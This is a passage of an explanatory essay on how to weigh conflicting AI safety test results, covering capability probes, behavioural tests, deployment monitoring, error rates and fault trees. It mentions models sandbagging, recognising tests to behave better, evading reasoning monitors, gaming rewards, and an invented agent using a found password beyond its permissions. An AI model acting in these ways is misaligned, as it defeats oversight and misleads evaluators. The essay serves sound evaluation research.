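# Combining conflicting test results when judging whether an AI system is unsafe

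## The decision and the three kinds of evidence

AI safety evaluation means examining an AI system to find out whether it could cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and outside firms all do it. No single method covers everything that could go wrong, so they use several, which fall into three broad kinds: probes of what a system can do, tests of how it behaves, and monitoring of what it does in use. Their results often conflict, and someone then has to decide whether one bad result is enough to treat the system as unsafe or whether good results elsewhere can outweigh it.

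In an invented example, a company has built an AI agent that writes and runs code for its users with little supervision. Testers push the agent as hard as they can to break into a practice computer network, and it succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, which is more than the limit the company set beforehand. A second team gives the agent 1,000 staged office tasks, each with a chance to open data it has no permission to use, and it never does. The company's own engineers have also worked with the agent for six weeks. In one session, it logged into a server with a password it had found in a file. The engineer's instruction was vague, and nobody can tell from the record whether it covered the login.

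The company could release the agent, hold it back, release it with restrictions, or keep testing. Releasing a dangerous agent could do great harm, while delaying a safe one costs money and deprives people of a useful product.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in late 2026 with its model GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI determined that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. On most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, it performed much like its predecessor. OpenAI released it with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz read the similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment had worsened, because he thought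 the predecessor was already "pretty misaligned" and the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

### Who produces the evidence, and when

A capability probe tests whether the system can do a dangerous thing when testers push it to do its best. They push because a model that refuses a request in ordinary chat may comply after a change of wording or some extra training, and a determined attacker would try both. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its testers reword prompts, train the model further on the task, get round its safeguards, and add "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. In a typical cyber probe, the model must find an item that testers have hidden in a target computer system.

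Most of this work happens before release, under time pressure. In the institute's pilot scheme, automated tests take a few days. Surprising or worrying results then trigger up to several weeks of expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model, and sometimes "uplift" studies, which compare people working with and without the AI. Developers also run capability probes, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that these differ widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence they yield. The result is usually a success rate, which testers compare with the performance of human experts or earlier models. A system that succeeds at the task is said to fail the probe.

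A behavioural test measures what the system tends to do in staged situations, which is usually called its "propensity". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety eval" only for tests of this kind and not for measurements of specific capabilities, though many other writers use it for both. Developers do much of the testing internally, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports. However, in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house tests on the other's released models, and some outside firms publish scores of their own.

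A behavioural result is normally a rate. For example, the firm Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The UA.News article *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the rate as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Somebody has to set a limit before either rate counts as a pass or a failure.

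Deployment monitoring means observing what the system does in real use, inside or outside the developer's company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three sources of information: data on how the model is integrated and used, usage data from the applications built on it, and records of incidents and their effects. The developer is well placed to collect much of this information and can start before the model is released to the public. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors its frontier models across most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

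Monitoring can produce a rate, such as the number of bad replies per 100,000 conversations, or a record of a single odd event, like the agent's login. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Outsiders are starting to see such records. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement for the evaluation group Apollo Research to assess several claims, including whether OpenAI's models have ever attempted subversion during internal use.

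Monitoring shows how people actually use a system, so nobody has to guess, but harm may occur before monitoring reveals the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users wrote to it in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release.

### Errors, counted in 100 systems

A *failing result* is a test result that, taken alone, suggests the system is unsafe. A *flag* is a formal finding that the system is unsafe, or that people must treat it as unsafe, with a stated consequence such as a delayed release. A person decides whether to raise a flag by applying a rule to one or more results.

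In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 10 are unsafe. The *base rate*, the probability that a system is unsafe before anyone sees any test results, is therefore 10 in 100. Evaluators give every system the same single test and flag each one that fails.

| | Fails the test: flag | Passes the test: no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Safe systems | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
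| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe systems that fail the test, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe systems that fail it, here 9 of 90, or 10%. A *miss* is an unsafe system that passes, and a *false alarm* is a safe system that fails. This example has 2 misses and 9 false alarms.

Nine of the test's 17 flags are wrong. Safe systems outnumber unsafe ones nine to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 50 of the 100 systems were unsafe, the same test would produce 45 flags, and 40 of them would be right.

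Each test has its own sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but misses and false alarms depend on the whole decision, because a company with three tests may catch with one what another misses. Nobody can fill in such a table with confidence for real AI systems, because nobody has a list of which systems are truly unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current methods give unreliable assessments of both capabilities and propensities.

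### Two meanings of "independent"

In AI policy, calling a test independent usually means that someone other than the developer ran it. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an independent evaluator should likewise hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. This usefully protects against conflicts of interest.

Two tests are independent in the statistical sense if, once we know whether the system is safe, an error by one test gives no information about errors by the other. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 80%, so that each misses 20 of every 100 unsafe systems. If their errors are statistically independent, both tests will miss about 4 of the 100. If they instead miss the same 20, the second test catches no unsafe systems that the first missed.

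Different testers can still make related errors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They were outsiders, but they state that they worked solely from Anthropic's own internal report. If that report had left out an incident, their review would most likely have missed it too. Anthropic has since started to give a METR team employee-like access, which ought to reduce this dependence. Two companies' test suites can have the same problem. If a model recognises both suites as tests and behaves well in both, the two passes share one cause. Conversely, a single team can run two tests whose errors are unrelated.

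### Why the results disagree

Sometimes the tests concern different claims. The invented agent can break into a network, but it never opened data without permission in 1,000 staged tasks. Both can be true, because the first is about ability and the second is about tendency. Tests can also differ in subtler ways. In *What Did We Actually Measure*, Batalis (2026) compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from four options. Both questions test geography, but they give different kinds of evidence. Similarly, Batalis argues, a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols has not shown that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a model may be able to supply dangerous information without being much use to a malicious person, who might find the same information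 elsewhere.

Results can also differ because the conditions differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can shift by about 5 to 20 percentage points with the format of the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a larger gap. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted the misbehaviour, and after release the researchers applied the same grader to real traffic. Most forecasts fell within a factor of about two to five of the rate in real use. For one behaviour, a way of gaming the training reward that the researchers call "calculator hacking", the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. The model and the grader were the same in both measurements,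 and Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

The tests also make errors, and the kind of error depends on the method. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement* that capability probes can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The testers may not have pushed hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Probes can also overestimate a model, which the AI Security Institute notes will happen if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. In behavioural tests, a model that detects the staging may behave better than it would elsewhere, and the agent's clean record on 1,000 office tasks is open to this doubt. Monitoring works best when a model writes out its reasoning, including any intention to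 cheat, where a monitor can read it. According to the system card that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this sort of monitoring in some tests.

Finally, two results can differ by chance alone. The real rate of calculator hacking is 35.2 per 100,000. If two teams each examined 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with a perfect grader, each team would have about a 70% chance of finding no cases. About four times in ten, only one team would find the behaviour, even though both ran the same test on the same model under the same conditions. Small samples are common where testing is expensive. In the AI Security Institute's red-teaming, for example, testers usually try each scenario only once.

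### Three positions

There are three main positions on what the company should do with its mixed results. Under the one-failure rule, it flags the system if any method gives a failing result. Under a k-of-n rule, it flags the system if at least k of the n methods give failing results, for instance two of three. Under a weighing rule, it judges the combined strength of all the results, so strong passes can offset a failure.

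Water regulators, statisticians and safety engineers faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Each must use several imperfect measurements to judge something they cannot observe directly, such as the health of a river, the presence of a disease or the future safety of an industrial plant.

The verdict on the invented agent depends on which rule the company uses. Under the one-failure rule, the company must flag the agent at once because of the 6 break-ins. Under a two-of-three rule, the verdict depends on whether the unexplained login counts as a failure, which the rule does not specify. Under a weighing rule, the company has to decide how much weight to give 1,000 clean office tasks against a demonstrated ability to break into networks, and whether the two bear on the same danger at all.

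## Sorting results by the claim each one tests

Two results conflict only if they cannot both be right. To check, evaluators have to write down the claim behind each result: what the system does, under what conditions, and how often. By that standard, the invented agent's 6 break-ins and its 1,000 clean office tasks do not conflict, because an agent that is able to break in may still not do so during office work.

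The unexplained login, however, may conflict with the second team's result. If the engineer's instruction did not cover the login, the agent used access that nobody had given it, which the second team looked for 1,000 times and never saw. This is the only possible conflict among the company's three results.

Results with the same label can test different claims. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) separates two questions that are both labeled "dangerous content": whether a model ever produces it, and whether the model meaningfully increases the harm its users can do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that authors state how a score should be interpreted, which population it covers, how they ran the test and what decision it will inform. If evaluators recorded these four things beside each result, many apparent conflicts would disappear.

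### From ability to harm

For an AI system to cause a particular harm, several things usually have to go wrong together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a risk scenario as an ordered chain from a hazard to a harm, which includes human actions and barriers that hold or fail. In its simplest form, the chain has three links:

Harm = the system can do it AND the system or a user tries it AND the safeguards fail.

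An AND statement is false if any part is false. A real inability rules out this pathway, as does a safeguard that always works. A capability probe that finds a dangerous ability therefore establishes only the first part.

Most systems offer more than one pathway, however. The invented agent could break into a real network in at least two ways:

- Misuse: it can break in, a user asks it to, and the safeguards against users fail.
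- Own initiative: it can break in, it tries to without being asked, and the safeguards against the agent itself fail.

Harm follows if either pathway is complete, so an OR joins the two. Safety engineers draw this structure as a fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the engineer starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the failures that could produce it. The method was first used on a large scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A "minimal cut set" is a group of failures that is enough to cause the event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. Each bullet above is one minimal cut set in the agent's tree.

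For a system to be safe, then, every pathway must have at least one broken link. OpenAI's safety framework has the same form. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it requires that one or more claims about safeguards sufficiently address each plausible known route to severe harm.

Both pathways, misuse and the agent attacking on its own initiative, require the ability to break in, so proof that the agent lacked this ability would rule out both. A clean behavioural record can rule out only the second, because misuse does not depend on the agent's own inclinations. Nobody asked the agent to attack a network in the 1,000 office tasks, so those tasks provide no evidence against misuse. The company would need to know whether the agent refuses such a request and whether anything else would stop the attack, but it has no results on either question.

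A pass on the hacking probe would rule out only the pathways to harm that require hacking. An agent could still delete a customer's database because it misread an instruction, and Jackson and colleagues describe a risk assessment method that traces hazards from incompetence as well as competence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a narrow ability can matter a great deal when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities can combine into an effective one.

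The same structure gives a rough way to calculate the risk. The probability of harm along one pathway is the product of three probabilities: that the system is able to cause the harm, that it or its user makes an attempt if it is able, and that the safeguards fail if that attempt is made. With invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the result is 0.018. The last two probabilities depend on the first. An agent that can break into a network may also be able to disable the software that monitors it, so the company has to estimate how well its safeguards would work against a capable agent.

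When harm can occur through several pathways, the total risk is at least the risk from the largest pathway and at most the sum of the risks from all of them. If the probability of harm is 0.10 from misuse and 0.018 from the agent's own initiative, the total is between 0.10 and 0.118. Even if the agent never caused harm on its own initiative, the total would fall by at most 0.018.

Fault trees fit AI imperfectly because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the classical methods assume engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, which is a poor assumption for language models in open-ended settings. Evaluators can close every pathway on their list and still miss one they never thought of.

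### A study of models with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured two links of the misuse pathway separately. They tested what each model could do without safeguards and how often it complied with dangerous requests when the safeguards were on. The four models, all now old, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

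The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used each model's accuracy on WMDP-Chem as a lower bound on its knowledge. WMDP-Chem is a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could help someone make weapons. The questions are harmless enough that models almost never refuse to answer them.

For the second measurement, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those an attacker might make. They gave each model the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a filter model, classified as unsafe. An automated grader judged whether the model complied.

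Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) set limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance to interpret their results. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, their summary of the study, they call these limits arbitrary and say that the exercise is not a formal safety evaluation.

| Model | Accuracy on weapons-related chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests | Reading under the illustrative limits |
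|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | May be safe if the company controls access |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights |

Releasing a model with "open weights" means publishing the numbers that define it, so that anyone can run it and train its safeguards away. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would group o1 with GPT-4o and might hold it back, while someone who saw only the compliance rates would group it with Claude and Gemini and might think it safe to release with open weights. Both would be wrong under the study's limits, because o1 has the dangerous knowledge and its refusals keep users from getting it.

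How the results are interpreted also depends heavily on the limits. If accuracy of up to 80% were acceptable, all four models would pass on capability, and GPT-4o's 50% compliance would mainly be a reason for concern about its successors.

The numbers are weak evidence about chemical weapons. Five compliant answers out of 39 are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 27%, so the true rate could be above the 20% limit. Multiple-choice knowledge is also only indirect evidence that a model could give practical help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that evaluators use such substitutes because nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help.

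Bowen and colleagues also consider an objection to running both tests. Under the AND logic, showing either that a model is incapable or that it reliably refuses is enough to break the pathway, so the other test seems unnecessary. They reply that evaluations should also guide planning. Refusal tests on an incapable model indicate whether the safeguards would hold in a more capable one, and capability tests on a model that reliably refuses show what an attacker would gain by getting past its safeguards.

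One broken link is enough only if it really is broken, and both tests can miss things. A review of company reports found that most companies published results from only one of the two tests, or neither. OpenAI's report on o1 was the main exception.

### What one success proves

A claim that a system has a dangerous capability is a claim that there is at least one way of prompting, equipping or training it that gets it to do the dangerous thing. Claims that something exists are much easier to prove than to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". One real unicorn would prove the claim, but failing to see one in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

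*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. Completing a task shows that a system can do at least that much, but failing doesn't set an upper limit on its ability, because the system might succeed with better tools or more training. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When a project called Naptime gave the same model different supporting software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

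Newer models show similar jumps. On one game in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the surrounding software let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found a large gap. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

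*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls this the difference between competence (having the ability) and performance (showing it). The lower scores measured performance accurately but were far too low as estimates of competence.

Failed attempts to draw out a dangerous capability are still some evidence that the system lacks it. Suppose testers initially think there is a 50% chance that a system has the capability. Suppose also that, if it does, each method of drawing the capability out has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. After ten methods fail, the probability that the system has the capability falls to about 3%.

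Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable system would need a tool that none of the testers has thought of. The same ten attempts leave the probability at about 18%, and further attempts with the existing tools can't bring it below about 17%. To lower it further, testers would need to try new methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and this limit is one reason to take that conclusion seriously.

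Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current methods cannot establish upper bounds on capability, but they accept a narrower claim about misuse. If testers search for a capability better than any likely attacker could and find nothing, they can say that such an attacker would find nothing either, even if the capability exists. The testers would need advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, and the developer would have to keep attackers from stealing the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that today's evaluations meet these conditions. The argument doesn't apply to a system acting on its own initiative, because the system might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

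Behavioural tests are asymmetric too. Testers can place a model in a "honeypot", a staged situation where it seems possible to do harm undetected. If the model tries to do harm, that is evidence of misalignment, but if it doesn't, it may be well aligned or it may have recognised the test.

### When a demonstration proves less than it seems

The argument from existence works only if the demonstration is valid. The invented agent's six break-ins would prove little if the solution to the exercise had been online when the agent was trained, if the testers had accidentally left an unintended way in, or if a tester had supplied the decisive hint. Even a valid break-in proves only that the agent can get into the practice network. Whether it could get into a company's real network depends on the tools and permissions it would have there.

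Less obviously, a behavioural failure can be invalid because it reflects a different weakness from the one the test is meant to detect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

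Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. A concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately, so they do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Someone with two conflicting "refusal" results therefore has reason to compare the benchmarks' questions before asking which result is wrong.

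A single score can also mix several claims. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined how 81 models answered HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Three numbers per model predicted the answers clearly better than one did, so a single general tendency to refuse does not explain them. The three numbers covered direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

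A quarter of HarmBench is copyright requests, so a model could score poorly largely because it copies protected text, even if it refuses every question about chemical weapons. Evaluators can fix this by breaking the score into its items and assigning each item to a pathway. Stewart and colleagues limit their finding to the models they examined, and it does not show that every safety score has the same defect.

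A valid failure can also be too mild or too rare to make a system unsafe. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary outcomes such as harmful or harmless. A binary score can count a rude remark the same as a working recipe for a poison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

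How much a rare behaviour matters depends on how heavily the system is used and how severe the harm is. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will occur about 100 times a day in a system that handles 10 million a day. Few people would call the system unsafe if that behaviour is a rude remark, but even one case is too many if it is usable help with a nerve agent. A low success rate on a capability probe is weak evidence of safety if an attacker can try again. The agent broke in on 30% of its attempts, so ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

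### The eight patterns

Three methods with two possible results each give eight patterns, shown in the table below. Ecologists use a similar table, the sediment quality triad, to interpret tests of polluted sediment. The table here assumes that all three results appear valid and concern the same harmful act, such as entering a computer system without permission. "Fail" in the first column means the probe found the dangerous capability.

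| Capability probe | Behavioural test | Monitoring | Most plausible reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | No sign of danger, as far as anyone has looked | Ask how hard the testers pushed, and plant known cases to see if the monitor catches them |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Able, with no sign that it tries | Test the safeguards against users who ask for the act, and look for signs that the model recognised the behavioural test |
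| Pass | Fail | Pass | Tries, but seems unable to succeed | Repeat the probe with better tools, and check that the staged scenario was realistic |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Both earlier tests missed something, or the monitoring record is wrong | Verify the record, then replay the session in the test environment |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Able and inclined; in real use, safeguards have held, no occasion has arisen, or the monitor has missed it | Attack the safeguards and test the monitor before widening access |
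| Fail | Pass | Fail | Able, and does it in real use; the behavioural test was unrealistic or too small | Search the logs for similar cases and build new scenarios from them |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Does it in tests and in use; the probe was too weak or demanded more skill than the act needs | Repeat the probe with the tools and permissions the system has in use |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The whole pathway may be open | Restrict the system first, then find out which safeguards failed |

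The next check can overturn any of these readings. The hypothetical agent failed the probe and passed the behavioural test, so it belongs in the second row if the engineer's instruction covered the login. If it didn't, and the login counts as the same kind of act as a break-in, the agent belongs in the sixth row. The company can learn a lot by asking the engineer what the instruction meant.

### When only monitoring fails

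A failure that appears only in monitoring can outweigh passes on the other two tests, because one genuine record can establish every link of the pathway. If a system really did something in use, it was able to do it, and either the system or a user tried. If nobody stopped it, the safeguards failed as well. The two passes showed only that testers had not managed to produce the act.

Either the record is wrong, the tests concerned a different claim, or at least one test missed something. The first possibility is worth checking carefully because monitors misclassify ordinary actions and users sometimes give permission in ways the record does not show. The second is also common. For example, logging in with a password from an open file takes no hacking skill, so an agent could do it after passing the hardest network probe, and the probe's result about hacking would still be correct.

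If the tests did miss something, how much else is in doubt depends on why they missed it. The behaviour may be rare, like the calculator hacking that a sample of 1,000 conversations would usually miss. In that case the test was sound but too small, and its other results still hold, though they may also miss rare events.

Test conditions may also have differed from those in real use. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks use a single exchange between user and model, so a problem that builds up over a long session would probably appear first in real use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities and tendencies after deployment, as with the bomb-making instructions in Morse code. Developers may also have updated the model or given it new tools since the tests, in which case the passes apply to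 an earlier system.

The most troubling explanation is that the model recognised the tests and behaved differently in them. Replaying the recorded session can help separate this explanation from the others. If the model repeats the act in the replay, the original tests probably lacked something that the session contained. If it behaves well in several replays, the act may be rare, the replay may have left out part of the real environment, or the model may have recognised the replay as a test. Evaluators can vary the realism of the replay to see which. If recognition is the cause, every pass from the same set of tests is in doubt, including passes on dangers that monitoring has never detected.

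## Measuring how often the tests are wrong, singly and together

The hypothetical agent passed all 1,000 of its office tasks. How much this should reassure the company depends on how often an agent that does open forbidden data would pass the same test. To find out, the company has to run the test on systems for which it already knows whether they open forbidden data.

### Estimating the two error rates

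Evaluators can create an unsafe system on purpose by training a fault into a model. Researchers call the result a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. Suppose the company builds 20 agents that sometimes open forbidden files, and 16 of them fail its test. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but with only 20 agents the true figure could be from about 56% to 94%.

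To measure the false-alarm rate, the company runs the same test on agents that lack the fault and counts how many fail. This is harder because somebody first has to establish that those agents are safe. The original model, before the company trained the fault into it, is a natural choice, but it may have a milder version of the same fault.

The known trait does not have to be dangerous. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to leave a marker when it recognises a test, even if it never mentions this in its reasoning. Researchers can use the marker to label each prompt, then check other methods of detecting recognition against those labels.

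Testing one faulty agent 20 times shows how reliably the test catches that agent, but not what share of faulty agents it would catch. Repeating the test is still worthwhile, because a verdict that changes from run to run needs more runs to support it.

Many tests also rely on an AI model to grade the answers, so people need to regrade a random sample without seeing the first grade. The sample has to include answers that the grader passed. Otherwise, the check can find false alarms but not unsafe answers that the grader missed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of refusals in English and five Indian languages, checked its automated grader against a second automated grader and native speakers.

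Published error rates for AI safety tests are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that laboratories routinely build reference models with a known capability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact number of both failures and trials. The newest report dates from May 2025, so practice may have improved since.

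More openness would solve only part of the problem. A fault that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. A reference model may also misbehave openly in a scenario that the real target would detect as a test and pass, and Kaur points out that the measured sensitivity is then too high. The figures also go out of date, since a test that caught 80% of last year's faulty models may catch a smaller share of this year's.

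### What a clean result proves

Even without knowing a test's sensitivity, evaluators can put an upper bound on how often the system fails under the test's conditions. If the system fails each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. A higher failure rate would have produced *n* clean runs less than 5% of the time.

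For small *p*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after the agent's 1,000 clean tasks, it could still be as high as 0.3%.

The table below shows how likely a model is to complete a test without giving a single harmful answer, using figures from Kaur. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100.

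| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass a test the size of AdvBench more often than not. Evaluators would need about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of a pass below 5%.

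These figures assume independent runs, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. If the 1,000 office tasks came from 40 templates with 25 tasks each, and *ρ* were 0.1, they would count as about 294 independent tasks. The upper bound would rise from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

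The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

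### Weighing one failure against many passes

The company needs more than an upper bound to work out how far a result should change its judgment. Statisticians measure this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. The company multiplies its earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio to get the new odds.

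In the earlier example of 100 systems, the test had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so a failing result has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8. It raises the odds that a system is unsafe from 1:9 to 8:9. A passing result has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, which lowers the odds from 1:9 to 2:81.

Kaur applies this to a benchmark on which an unsafe model gives harmful answers at some rate and an acceptably safe model gives them at half that rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 0.07. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result multiplies them by only 0.77. If the unsafe model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds.

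How much evidence the company needs depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose it thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. It should release the model only if the evidence cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

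The paper also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this happens when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. Kaur notes that above about 0.27%, a single failure also points towards safety. At a rate of 1%, for example, the unsafe model would give about five harmful answers in 520 and the safe one two or three, so a single harmful answer makes the safe model more likely.

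The comparison also assumes that a safe model may sometimes fail. If a safe model would never fail, one valid failure shows that the model is unsafe, however many other runs it passes. The company therefore has to decide whether any failure rate above zero is acceptable before it asks whether one failed run is enough. Kaur treats capability separately for a similar reason, because a single reproducible success is strong evidence that a model has the capability.

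Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. In an invented example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark where the unsafe rate is 0.1%. But a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a good test. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failures would provide less evidence of safety than one failure in the original example.

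The campaign has to count as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an expert who adapts each prompt to the last reply is not running independent tests.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The harm rates are assumptions, not measurements of current models. The paper's main conclusion is that benchmarks of today's size can provide good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones. This holds over a wide range of assumptions, though the exact thresholds depend on which rates are compared.

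### How many failed runs make a failed test

If some failures are acceptable, the company needs a rule for how many is too many. US states have the same problem with rivers. The Clean Water Act requires them to list waters that don't meet quality standards, and listing starts an expensive process of planning and clean-up. *Statistical Assessment of Violations of Water Quality Standards under Section 303(d)* (Smith, Ye and colleagues, 2001) examined the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) guideline for this decision. States were to list a stretch of water if more than 10% of its measurements broke the limit for, say, dissolved oxygen or bacteria.

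Such a measurement is called an exceedance. Virginia measured each site about once a quarter and reviewed the results every two years, so a decision might depend on eight measurements.

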